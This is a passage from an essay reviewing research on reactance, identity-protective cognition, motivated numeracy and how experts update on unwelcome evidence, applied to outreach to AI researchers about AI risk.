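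Reactance researchers often cite a 1989 study to show that a legal ban, which removes an option completely, arouses reactance. Underage American college students in the study drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. This is weak evidence that the law caused the increase, unless drinking did not also rise among similar students whose drinking age stayed the same. Schumpe and Leander cite work suggesting that reactance is stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterward. They explain this with a theory in which motivation rises with the difficulty of an action but collapses once the action becomes impossible. AI researchers might therefore resent a proposed limit on training large models more than one already in force, especially if they think their objections could still defeat it.

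A restriction can have a negative effect even when there is a good reason for it. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, an experiment with fewer than 60 people, even a legitimate restriction left participants with less positive motivation than no restriction did.

### The freedoms of AI researchers

AI researchers have more at stake than someone reading a sunscreen poster. The table lists freedoms that outreach might threaten, with invented examples of demands and responses.

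| Freedom | Demand that might threaten it | How a researcher might restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research topic | "You must stop making models more capable." | Propose a more ambitious project in the same area |
| Publishing results or code | "You have no right to release this." | Release it sooner, or in more detail |
| Choosing an employer | "No decent person could work there." | Stay, and encourage friends to apply |
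| Judging the risk for oneself | "No reasonable person could disagree." | State a low estimate in public |
| Taking no position | "You have to sign or explain yourself." | Refuse to discuss the subject |

Some of these responses would hurt an advocate's cause even if nobody's beliefs changed. A researcher who releases her code early to make a point may have the same estimate of the danger as before.

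Reactance can explain failed outreach only where researchers felt pressured. Many have encountered the arguments in technical papers, or in conversations where nobody demanded anything. If they rejected the arguments in those settings as firmly as in open letters, something other than reactance must explain it. A researcher could still feel pressured by a polite argument if she knows its author wants her laboratory closed, but an experimenter would have to ask her whether she did, not assume it.

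Most of the experiments tested health messages on members of the public, so it is hard to predict how large the effect would be in researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which controlling messages aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand. A successful researcher with firm opinions about her field might fit that description. But an advocate who says "you must" usually has no power over her, so she may find the demand easy to ignore.

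Health advice also differs from outreach in who benefits. Advice about smoking is meant to protect the reader, while an advocate may ask a researcher to give up work she loves for everyone's sake. Ma and colleagues left out studies of requests that mainly benefit other people, such as organ donation, in case the motives differed, so their results provide little evidence about this kind of sacrifice.

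Years of demands might increase researchers' reactance. Siegel and Rosenberg have proposed that a person who is still angry about one threat becomes more sensitive to the next, so that reactance builds in a spiral. But other experiments suggest that people can vent their reactance on one message and then resist the next one less. If so, a researcher who has just mocked an open letter might be more willing than usual to listen to a careful argument from someone else.

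## Identity-protective cognition and its contested evidence

A researcher may resist an argument, even one that demands nothing of her, because accepting its conclusion would set her apart from colleagues whose respect she needs. This is called identity-protective cognition. Many experiments have found that people interpret evidence in ways that favor their political side, but it is less certain that they do so to protect their standing in a group. The most famous claim in this research, that people who are good with numbers are the most biased, has mostly failed to replicate.

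### Cultural cognition

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues did much of the early work. Their theory of cultural cognition, which builds on the anthropologist Mary Douglas's ideas, is that people judge risks and experts in line with the values of their cultural group. It places people on two scales. The first, from hierarchy to equality, measures how comfortable someone is with ranks and authority, as in armies, churches and large companies. The second, from individualism to community, measures how far someone thinks people should look after themselves. A strong individualist would agree, for instance, that successful businesspeople may enjoy their wealth however they like.

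The scales measure different things, so someone can favor both strict ranks and strong obligations to the community. But most disputes over environmental and technological risks set people who favor hierarchy and individualism against people who favor equality and community, according to *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). The theory holds that hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, so evidence that industry is dangerous threatens something they care about. Egalitarian communitarians already suspect industry of creating inequality, so they find the same evidence easy to accept. In the United States, hierarchical individualists tend to be Republicans and egalitarian communitarians tend to be Democrats, so many experiments ask about party and ideology instead.

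Kahan and his colleagues designed the scales for the general public. Applying the theory to AI researchers assumes that a research field can work like a cultural group. Kahan's study of judges also suggests that professional training sometimes reduces the bias.

### Why siding with one's group can make sense

Identity protection sounds like a failure of reason, but Kahan and colleagues argue that it is often sensible for the individual. Their argument has three premises:

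1. One person's belief about a public risk has almost no effect on the risk. A man who changes his mind about climate change does not change the climate.
2. On some issues, a factual belief has become a badge of membership in a group. A member who holds the wrong belief may lose the trust of friends, his place in the community or even his livelihood.
3. People tend to handle information in ways that serve their own interests.

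People will therefore tend to credit evidence on these issues that supports their group's view and find fault with the rest. If everyone does this, the public will be slow to recognize real dangers, which can be disastrous for society. But no individual can fix that by changing their own mind, so each still has reason to side with their group.

The second premise limits the argument to a few issues. Americans don't divide over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections or whether cell phone radiation is harmful, and Kahan and colleagues expect people to use the best evidence on such questions. Identity protection can therefore explain resistance to outreach only if dismissing AI risk has become a sign of group membership among the researchers being approached. The theory predicts little about a laboratory whose staff disagree about the risk but remain on good terms.

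The first premise fits some AI researchers better than others. Someone who decides whether a company releases a new model can affect the risk, so a false belief could do great harm to her and everyone else. A junior engineer may reasonably think that if he quits, the company will replace him within a month. In that case his beliefs have little effect on the risk, but they may matter a lot to the people who review his papers and recommend him for jobs.

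The argument also has a gap. The penalties in the second premise fall on people who say the wrong thing, so someone who privately accepts an unpopular conclusion can avoid them by keeping quiet. To explain what people believe, the theory needs another assumption, perhaps that most people find it hard to pretend among friends for years. Without it, the argument predicts silent acceptance as readily as sincere disbelief, and an advocate at a conference could not easily distinguish the two.

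### Judging experts by their conclusions

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2010), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman tested whether people's values affect whom they accept as an expert. About 1,500 American adults read about invented scientists whose credentials included degrees from elite universities and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Each scientist had supposedly written a book about climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. The experimenters randomly varied whether the book described the risk as high or low.

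When the climate scientist warned of serious danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When the same scientist played down the danger, hierarchical individualists were more likely than egalitarian communitarians to accept him as an expert. If people discount experts in this way, both sides can sincerely believe that most real experts agree with them.

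A machine learning researcher might similarly decide that a colleague who warns about extinction was never much of a scientist. But a difference in how people rate an expert can arise even if nobody cares about belonging to a group. Suppose two people each think there is an 80% chance that a scientist is reliable. A reliable scientist gives the right answer 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50% of the time. The scientist says that a certain danger is real. One listener had thought there was a 10% chance of this, and the other 90%. By Bayes' rule, the skeptic's confidence that the scientist is reliable becomes

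(0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.144 / 0.244 ≈ 59%

where 0.18 is the skeptic's probability that a reliable scientist would say this (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). The same calculation raises the believer's confidence in the scientist to about 87%. The two now disagree about his expertise, although they began with the same opinion of him and reasoned in the same way.

The skeptic's belief in the danger also rises, from 10% to about 34%, so a person can think less of an expert for giving a warning and still be partly persuaded by it.

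*Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (van der Linden, 2017) argues that Kahan's theory also predicts that telling the public about a scientific consensus will drive people further apart, and that this prediction has largely failed. Van der Linden was defending his own research against Kahan's criticism, so he was not a neutral judge. But the meta-analysis by Rode, Dent and Ditto supports him on this point, since it found no average backfire among conservatives who read about the climate consensus.

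### The skin cream problem

Kahan and colleagues tested whether disputes over science persist because people reason badly or because they use good reasoning to defend their group. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Each person then read about one invented study. In one version, researchers had given a new skin cream to some patients with rashes and not to others. Participants saw the four counts below, without the percentages.

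| | Rash got worse | Rash got better | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not.

Most people look at the 223 and conclude that the cream is harmful. Some compare it with the 75 beside it and notice that most users got worse. This ignores the patients who went without the cream, most of whom also got worse. Others compare the 223 with the 107 below it and notice that more users than non-users got worse. But there were also far more users, 298 against 128. The right comparison is between the shares:

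223 / (223 + 75) ≈ 74.8%

107 / (107 + 21) ≈ 83.6%

Rashes got worse less often among people who used the cream, so the data favored it. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the cream look helpful at a glance even though the data counted against it.

The other half of the experiment presented the same four numbers as data about cities. The columns showed how many cities with a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and how many without one, had seen crime rise or fall. Liberal Democrats would presumably hope to find that bans reduce crime, and conservative Republicans that they increase it.

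Across all versions, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. On the skin cream problem, high numeracy helped a lot, and three-quarters of people in the top tenth of numeracy scores were right. On the gun problem, only 57% of the top tenth were right. The next table shows how much more likely a highly numerate person (seven correct answers on the numeracy test) was to solve the gun problem than a less numerate person (three correct answers) with the same politics. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, in percentage points.

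| | Data favored own side | Data favored other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people get the right answer when the data favored their side, but it may not have helped the others at all, so highly numerate people were more divided than less numerate people. Among the less numerate, those whose side the data favored were 25 percentage points more likely to be right than those on the other side. Among the highly numerate, the gap was 45 points.

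Kahan and colleagues call this motivated numeracy. In their explanation, everyone first sees the tempting but wrong answer. People who like that answer accept it, however good they are with numbers, while those who dislike it look harder, and the numerate ones among them find the mistake.

Highly numerate people did no worse than others with unwelcome data, so the result doesn't show that intelligence makes people less rational about politics, though people often cite it for that claim. The experiment also can't show a backfire, because it didn't measure whether reading the data changed anyone's opinion of gun control. The central finding, a 20-point difference between the two gaps, had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4.

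### Failed replications

Several teams have repeated the motivated numeracy experiment, and most have not found the effect. If the effect were real, it would make outreach to AI researchers harder, because they are highly numerate and could use that skill to explain away even an advocate's best data.

The earliest failure to replicate the effect came from a weak test. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave students at Brown University nine problems each and found political bias, but no sign that it grew with numeracy. Their main analysis covered 55 students, and only 1% of the full group of 76 called themselves conservative. Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, argued that the study provided little evidence about the original finding. Giving each student several problems makes it easier to compare the problems, but testing how numeracy and politics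 affect people still requires many people who differ in both.

Kahan and Ellen Peters replied in a 2017 paper that rumors of the effect's nonreplication were greatly exaggerated. They blamed the failures on small, unrepresentative samples and reported finding the effect again with 1,596 people. This was a fair answer to Ballarini and Sloman, though a replication by the original team is less convincing than one by outsiders.

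In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) gave 746 participants, mostly British, a question about whether stricter border policies reduce radicalization among immigrants. Participants showed some political bias, but the more numerate were no more biased than the less numerate. This test also had limits. The researchers ran out of money before recruiting the 1,600 people they had planned. The average participant got 5.4 of the seven numeracy questions right, which made it hard to distinguish the very numerate from the fairly numerate. Participants also spent ten minutes researching the topic beforehand, which may have changed how they approached the problem.

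Reviewers disagree about the results of the larger study by Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 philosophy paper on the effect's proposed mechanism, lists the study among those that did not find the effect. Other reviewers call its results mixed.

The strongest test came from Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They published their analysis plan in advance and recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel built to represent the whole population, after checking with one of the original experimenters that it was representative enough. They used the original numbers but divided participants among five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

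The political bias persisted, with participants 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the data suited people's politics (11.1 points) or not (11.0 points). On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. The bias was about 19 points among people in the lower half of the numeracy scores and about 2 points among those in the upper half, though chance could explain the difference. Only the tax question produced a pattern similar to the original, and that could also be due to chance.

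This experiment answers Kahan's objection about samples and leaves little reason to think that skill with numbers makes people more biased. A few studies have found the effect, including one in Australia on climate change, so it may occur under conditions that nobody has identified. Taber and Lodge's finding that politically knowledgeable students became more extreme still stands, but they measured knowledge of politics rather than numeracy. The best guess from these experiments is that AI researchers' skill with data would help them recognize unwelcome results as well as welcome ones.

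### Identity or prior belief

The 9-point political bias still needs an explanation, and group loyalty is only one possibility. A conservative who thinks gun bans increase crime may see a table that seems to support this and not bother to check it. He might skip the check to stay in good standing with other conservatives, or because the answer looks right to him, just as a physicist checks a calculation less carefully when it gives the expected result.

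Writing about climate opinion in 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that people who sincerely want the right answer can still respond differently to the same evidence if they trust different sources. A researcher who remembers that an organization made several wrong predictions about AI may dismiss its new report. This could look like identity protection to the organization, although he would treat any forecaster with that record the same way.

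There is a hint in the original experiment that prior beliefs matter. Regardless of politics, people were much more accurate when the data showed crime increasing after a gun ban than when the data showed it decreasing. The difference was 26 points for a person of average politics and numeracy. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban to be ineffective. This explanation attributes part of their results to prior beliefs rather than group loyalty.

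Separating the two explanations is hard because political identity and belief are correlated. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* reports a correlation of .56 between being liberal and supporting gun control in a sample of about 300 people. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tried to separate identity from belief statistically in three studies that measured people's factual beliefs beforehand. They found that political identity still had an effect of its own, but that the effect was not larger among better reasoners, who instead relied more on their prior beliefs.

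In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) found a similar result among 1,000 American adults. Motivated numeracy appeared when they grouped people by their earlier attitude to the question, but not when they grouped them by political identity. They registered their plan only after collecting and analyzing 429 people's answers, so the registration is a weaker safeguard. Stagnaro and colleagues did not find that numeracy increased the influence of either politics or prior beliefs. But when they accounted for prior beliefs, the effect of politics fell only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1, and agreement with prior beliefs had a separate effect of 6.1 points.

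The 8.1 points look like good evidence for identity, but part of it may come from measurement error. A survey question captures a person's real belief imperfectly, and politics can act as a second, indirect measure of that belief. Suppose politics has no effect of its own and only prior beliefs matter. If politics and the survey answers have a correlation of *c*, and the survey answers have a reliability of *r*, politics will still seem to matter. Its apparent effect, relative to that of prior beliefs, will be about

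*c*(1 − *r*) / (*r* − *c*²)

With *c* = .56 and a respectable reliability of .70, measurement error alone would produce a ratio of 0.43. The actual ratio was 8.1 / 6.1, or about 1.3, which error alone could produce only if the reliability were about .52. This calculation is rough, because the correlation comes from a different sample and the formula treats political identity as perfectly measured. It suggests that error probably explains some of the apparent effect of identity, and could explain all of it if the questions measured prior beliefs poorly.

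Studies using other methods have the same problem. *Neural correlates of belief change in political and non-political domains* (2026) reports brain scans of 43 people with firm left-wing views who read arguments against their beliefs. They were more resistant to changing political beliefs than non-political ones, and the political challenges produced more activity in regions associated with thinking about oneself. That fits identity protection, but people may also have thought longer about their political beliefs and have better reasons for them, and a scan can't rule this out. *Understanding factual belief polarization* found that people who most dislike their political opponents are the most likely to hold factual beliefs that match their own attitudes. The dislike could be a cause or a result of those beliefs.

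Both explanations may also be true of the same person at different times. A young researcher may learn from her supervisor that talk of AI catastrophe is unserious and accept this because she wants to fit in. Ten years later, she may reject a new argument only because it conflicts with what she has long believed. Her group influenced that belief, but she is no longer rejecting the argument to protect her place in the group.

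An experiment could come closer to an answer by changing the social risk of dissent while keeping the evidence the same. AI researchers would read the same report, and half would learn beforehand that their colleagues would see their answers. Prior beliefs would be the same in both halves, so greater resistance among those whose answers were public would point to concern about the group. Asking everyone again in private a month later would help show whether the pressure had changed their beliefs or only what they were willing to say.

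### Clearer evidence and more facts

In several experiments, making data easier to read has helped people interpret it a good deal more accurately. We would expect little improvement if they misread the data because they were defending a group.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants the same kind of table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had affected support for Islamic extremism. At first, participants did better when the right answer suited their ideology. When they saw the table again, instructions on how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, while being given the percentages reduced it substantially. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because participants in both experiments saw the problem twice.

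Yu and Opfer replaced the table with shaded lines showing each proportion. This raised accuracy by 75% and helped whether the data supported people's politics or contradicted them. In the Brown University study, Ballarini and Sloman had some students choose among competing explanations of the data before answering. Among the more numerate students, the accuracy gap between problems with welcome and unwelcome data shrank from 25 points to 3. Among the less numerate, it shrank from 26 to 11, but their overall accuracy also fell from 28% to 13%, so the smaller gap probably reflected confusion rather than fairer reasoning.

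These results fit Kunda's view that people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they can't build a respectable case against it. But the percentages settled the question in these experiments, and no column of figures in a report on AI risk can settle whether developers will lose control of their systems, so researchers will have more room to disagree.

Facts can also moderate people's views on questions that a single table of data can't settle. In *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) randomly gave some of their 1,011 participants a large set of credible facts for and against gun control, with a small reward for learning them. These participants learned facts on both sides, and their policy views became more moderate. The change was still visible a month later. This suggests a different picture from the one many people draw from the frequent link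 between political knowledge and extreme views, which they take as evidence that partisans use facts to defend their side.

This is a much better test of the effect of information than a correlation between knowledge and extremity, because the facts went to randomly chosen people. The reward may have mattered, however, because people ordinarily lack such an incentive to learn unwelcome facts. Advocates could try something similar by paying skeptical AI researchers to review the evidence on both sides. If the result carries over, firm skeptics would most likely become somewhat less firm in their views, and so would some worried researchers.

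### Self-affirmation and trusted messengers

Researchers who think identity is the problem have mainly tried two remedies. One is self-affirmation, in which a person first thinks or writes about something she values in herself, such as being a good friend. Feeling secure about this is supposed to make being wrong about something else less threatening. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported that people who did this exercise became more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment.

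In later studies, published by Benjamin Lyons and colleagues in 2021, separate research teams found that self-affirmation exercises had little effect on political attitudes, factual beliefs or dislike of the other party. Connor and colleagues also doubt self-affirmation because, they say, it grew out of research on stereotype threat, which has not replicated well. This objection is weaker, because Steele proposed self-affirmation years before research on stereotype threat began. An advocate who opened a seminar by asking machine learning researchers to write about their personal values would also probably put some of them off.

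The other remedy is to have someone from inside the group deliver the message. In a 2010 experiment on the HPV vaccine, Kahan and colleagues attributed arguments to invented experts whose appearance and publications suggested particular values. People with opposing values disagreed less when each argument came from the expert they least expected to make it. In 2021, Sophia Pink and colleagues found that unvaccinated Republicans became more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine after seeing Republican leaders endorse it. But the messenger doesn't always matter. In Nyhan and Reifler's experiments, the name of the news outlet made no difference to how people responded to corrections.

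An insider may persuade people for reasons other than identity. A Republican who endorses a policy that Republicans usually oppose has less reason to exaggerate its benefits than a Democrat does, so his endorsement is better evidence. Similarly, a scientist who says his own life's work is dangerous has more to lose than an outsider who says the same, so even a listener who cared only about accuracy would take him more seriously.

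Insiders can also lose their standing by delivering the message. If AI researchers treat skepticism about catastrophe as part of belonging to the field, they may come to see a respected colleague who gives warnings as a former scientist turned activist. The remedy would then work best early, before the warnings became associated with the other side, or with messengers who kept doing research their colleagues admired.

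Connor and colleagues prefer instead to encourage identities that include a commitment to accuracy. People who pride themselves on careful reasoning might feel more threatened by being caught in a lazy argument than by changing their minds. Many scientists already think of themselves this way, so an advocate could appeal to that pride by asking a skeptical researcher what evidence would change her mind. Connor and colleagues suggest this approach for future research and did not test it.

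## How experts respond to evidence that threatens their field or identity

Expertise could make people more or less resistant to unwelcome evidence. Experts can think of objections that would not occur to most people, but they have also spent years learning which considerations matter, among colleagues who notice bad arguments. The few good studies of working professionals are mildly encouraging. Judges ignored political cues that swayed the public, and psychologists lost much of their confidence in findings that failed to replicate. But neither group was told that its life's work was harmful, and the evidence about people who are told this is much weaker.

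### What professionals stand to lose

The phrase "professional identity" covers at least three different stakes, and evidence can threaten one without affecting the others.

Some people bring a political identity to work. A judge who opposes abortion, for example, may have to rule in a case involving an abortion clinic. Her friends may dislike the ruling, but it should not hurt her standing among judges if it is legally sound.

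People can also be attached to their own findings. A psychologist who became known for one experiment has good reason to hope that other laboratories can repeat it. If they can't, she loses more than most of her colleagues do, and some of her rivals may welcome the result.

Evidence can also threaten the standing and income of a whole profession. If burning oil does serious harm, that is bad news for petroleum engineers whatever their politics, even those who have never published anything. Members of a profession may also punish colleagues who seem to endanger it. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, quote a 2006 interview with the economist David Card, whose research found that raising the minimum wage had only a minor effect on employment. Card said he had since stayed away from the subject, partly because he had lost friends who thought he and his co-author were "traitors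 to the cause of economics as a whole".

These stakes predict different patterns of resistance. Political identity should divide a profession along political lines, unless nearly all its members share the same politics. Attachment to findings should produce resistance mainly from the people who produced them. A threat to the whole profession should unite its members against the critic. An AI researcher could have all three at stake, but most studies of professionals examine only one.

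### Judges and lawyers

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) ran the best experiment on political identity at work, reported in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*. They recruited 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants imagined being a judge and decided two cases, each of which depended on how they interpreted an ambiguous law. The researchers randomly varied a detail that was legally irrelevant but likely to arouse political sympathies.

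One case concerned a ban on leaving "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. In one version, they were aid workers who left the water for people entering the United States illegally. In the other, they were construction workers who planned to drink it while building a border fence.

Members of the public responded to this difference much as their values would suggest. Among hierarchical individualists, who tend to favor clear ranks and self-reliance, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. Among egalitarian communitarians, who tend to favor equality and shared obligations, 52% ruled against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers.

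In the other case, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family planning center, warning it that a job applicant belonged to a group on the other side of the abortion debate. The center supported abortion rights in one version and opposed abortion in the other. The officer admitted the leak but said he had not known it was illegal. Participants had to decide whether his ignorance of the law was a defense under a law against "knowingly" violating the ban on such leaks.

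The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values than when it conflicted with those values. The figures are statistical model estimates, averaged over the two cases.

| Group | Effect of values on the verdict (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Public | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −5 (±12) |

The judges' figure is slightly negative, meaning their verdicts leaned a little against their own values, but this could easily be chance. An effect on judges of more than about 7 points would be hard to reconcile with the data. The lawyers' result is less certain, because the margin of error allows an effect of up to 16 points. The students' result is compatible both with no bias and with as much bias as the public showed.

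Participants also rated the dangers of various technologies and social trends. Judges with opposing values disagreed about climate change and marijuana legalization, much as the public did.

Judges can also respond to nonpolitical details. In experiments by Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie that Kahan and colleagues discuss, bankruptcy judges were more willing to cancel a student's credit card debt if she had spent the money on her sick mother rather than on a spring break trip. But liberal and conservative judges did not differ in this, and Kahan and colleagues argue that the reason for the spending was relevant to whether the student had been honest.

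### Why protection may stop where the training does

Kahan and colleagues attribute the results to pattern recognition. A strong chess player notices a promising position before working out the moves. A good physician quickly thinks of a few plausible diseases and orders tests accordingly. In the same way, law students and young lawyers work through many cases, learn which of their judgments were mistaken, and gradually build a mental stock of typical situations. When an experienced judge reads about the water containers, she notices legally relevant features, such as whether someone who leaves a reusable container for later use has thrown it away, and pays little attention to who the defendants are. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this ability "situation sense".

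On this account, the protection covers only the kind of problem a person has trained on. A judge hasn't practiced on climate problems and checked her answers, so outside the law she is as open to political influence as anyone else, and general intelligence doesn't protect her there. In another study that Kahan and colleagues cite, state judges averaged 1.23 correct answers on a short test of careful reasoning, compared with about 0.65 for the public. Kahan's theory of motivated numeracy, which has mostly failed to replicate, predicts more bias in people who reason this well, but the judges showed none in the legal cases.

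The experimenters tested for bias in the legal problems by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the judges' verdicts changed with it, but on climate change and marijuana they only asked for opinions. Two judges can disagree about the climate because they trust different newspapers, even if both weigh evidence fairly. The study is therefore good evidence that judges resist political bias in legal work, but it doesn't show that their reasoning is biased outside it.

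It is also uncertain how much of the resistance comes from training. Kahan and colleagues compared different people at one time and did not follow students through their careers, so the people who become judges may have been unusual to begin with. The problems may also have been easier for lawyers, since politics can make little difference where a profession has a settled answer. In the case of the police officer, between 82% and 95% of the lawyers found a violation, depending on their values and on which version they read.

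An older study by Redding and Reppucci suggests how judges respond to evidence when legal rules leave more of the decision open. They gave judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. According to Kahan and colleagues, the judges' politics did not affect whether they would admit the research as evidence, but did correlate with whether they treated it as decisive in ruling on the death penalty's constitutionality. Kahan and colleagues do not count this as bias, since the constitutional question legitimately depends on values. But an outsider would still have seen judges divide along political lines over how to use the same research.

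Kahan and colleagues expect climate scientists to resist political bias in their own field, as judges do in theirs. They cite surveys suggesting that scientists are less politically divided about the climate than the public is, but say a direct study of scientists would be stronger evidence. Their theory gives less reason to expect experts to resist bias about unprecedented events, such as losing control of an AI system, because experts can't have learned from earlier mistakes in judging such events.

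### Psychologists and failed replications

When teams of laboratories around the world tried to replicate 51 prominent psychology findings in three large projects, only about 55% held up. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, used replication projects like these to test how psychologists respond to bad news about their own field.

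The 1,096 psychologists in the analysis each read summaries of three published studies that other laboratories were repeating. For each study, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was larger than 0.1 standard deviations, McDiarmid's threshold for a more than trivial effect. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates.

McDiarmid compared these new estimates with what Bayes' rule would require. Suppose a psychologist's best guess is that an effect has a size of *m*₀, with uncertainty *s*₀ (a standard deviation), and a replication estimates it at *m*₁ with a standard error of *s*₁. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution, her new best guess should be an average of the two, weighted toward the more precise:

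(*m*₀ / *s*₀² + *m*₁ / *s*₁²) / (1 / *s*₀² + 1 / *s*₁²)

In an example from the dissertation, a psychologist guesses that an effect is 0.25 and thinks there is an 85% chance that it is more than trivial, which implies an *s*₀ of about 0.145. A large replication then finds an effect of only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Her best guess should fall to about 0.07, with an uncertainty of about 0.047, and her probability that the effect is more than trivial should drop from 85% to 27%.

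The next table gives the psychologists' average confidence that an effect was more than trivial.

| What the replication called for | Before | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| More confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction whether the news was good or bad for a finding. They moved about 60% as far as they should have under the model when the news was bad, and 40% as far when it was good. If they had mainly been defending their field's findings, we would expect them to have responded more readily to the good news.

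Falling short of the model is not necessarily a mistake. The model assumes that each replication was a fair test of the original effect. Suppose the psychologist in the example still thinks, after reading the replication, that there is a one in four chance that something went wrong and it tells her nothing. Her confidence should then be

0.75 × 27% + 0.25 × 85% ≈ 42%

rather than 27%. Doubts like this can't explain the whole shortfall, however. Among psychologists who gave a replication the highest possible ratings, confidence after bad news still averaged 17%, where the model called for 4%. Some of them may have been reluctant to give a number close to zero.

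McDiarmid also looked for signs of motivated reasoning and found few. Some of the psychologists had read about the replication methods in advance and predicted how they would respond to various results. When the real results arrived, they changed their minds slightly more than they had predicted. There was at most weak evidence that psychologists who had believed in an effect judged the methods more harshly after an unfavorable result.

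Personal investment had little effect either. Psychologists who hoped a finding would hold up lost more confidence after bad news than those who didn't, apparently because they started out more confident. Among people with equal starting confidence, each step up the five-point scale of investment was associated with a final confidence about 2 points higher, which is small compared with the average drop of 35 points and only just distinguishable from chance. *Can scientists change their minds?* (Gordon and Pfeiffer, 2021), a commentary on the journal version of the study, concludes that personal investment did not undermine updating.

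This is encouraging, but the study measured only a mild form of investment. Participants said whether they would prefer to see a finding supported or refuted, and a psychologist can hope that a colleague's result is true without having a career that depends on it. The psychologists were also paid to read a clear summary of the new evidence, which they could have ignored in ordinary life, and more than a quarter of those who completed the first part did not return for the second.

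McDiarmid reviews earlier experiments in which scientists, like the students in the 1979 death penalty study, rated research more highly when it agreed with them. Scientists may still learn from research that disagrees with them, despite this bias.

Protzko and Simons (2019), in *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, designed a closer test of attachment to one's own findings. They followed scientists who were collecting data for one or more of six replication projects, each shared among many laboratories. The scientists estimated the size of the original effect before collecting data, after seeing their own results, and again after seeing everyone else's. The conference abstract gives no results, but this design offers a way to measure the attachment. If 20 laboratories each test the same number of people equally well, a scientist's own data should count for 5% of the combined evidence.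 A scientist who lets her own data count for 30% is trusting it too much, perhaps because it is hers or because she knows exactly how carefully her team worked.

### Economists and the names behind statements

Javdani and Chang tested whether economists judge a statement by its content or by who made it. They asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how strongly they agreed with 15 statements by prominent economists, on topics such as globalization and intellectual property. For each statement, they randomly named a mainstream source, a less mainstream one, or no source.

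Economists agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream source. Agreement dropped by an average of 7.3%, or 0.22 standard deviations, and the pattern held for 12 of the 15 statements. Yet 82% of the participants said that one should judge a statement by its content alone.

Javdani and Chang interpret this as ideological bias combined with deference to authority. Deference seems to be the larger part in their data, because removing the name altogether reduced agreement by 11.3%, or 0.35 standard deviations, which is more than naming a less mainstream economist did. On average, even an unorthodox name seems to have increased agreement compared with no name, whereas it should have reduced agreement if economists were mainly reacting against outsiders.

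Using a name as a clue can also be reasonable. A respected economist is presumably less likely to say something foolish, and knowing who wrote a vague sentence can help a reader interpret it. But an earlier version of the paper, Javdani and Chang (2019), gives some reason to doubt that this fully explains the effect. Economists were as confident in their ratings without a name as with one. Specialists in the relevant area responded to the names about as much as everyone else, although they would presumably need such clues less. The effect also varied with the economists' own politics, as an ideological explanation would predict.

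Economists were no less sensitive to a claim's source when the subject was their own specialty. If that result is right, it limits how far the findings about judges generalize. The difference may be due to the task, since broad claims about fairness or economic method leave more room for interpretation than a legal problem with a familiar answer.

Politics may also influence economists' research. Javdani and Chang describe work by Jelveh and colleagues, who inferred economists' politics from campaign donations, petitions and the wording of their papers. Economists' politics correlated with the size of the effects they reported on policy-relevant questions. But their findings could also influence their politics, since an economist who keeps finding that taxes do little harm may move to the left.

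The experiment suggests that even highly trained people judge a claim more favorably when it comes from someone their field respects. It does not show economists resisting evidence that threatened them. The statements were opinions, not new findings, and nobody measured whether an unwelcome source pushed economists toward the opposite view.

### Oil professionals and video game players

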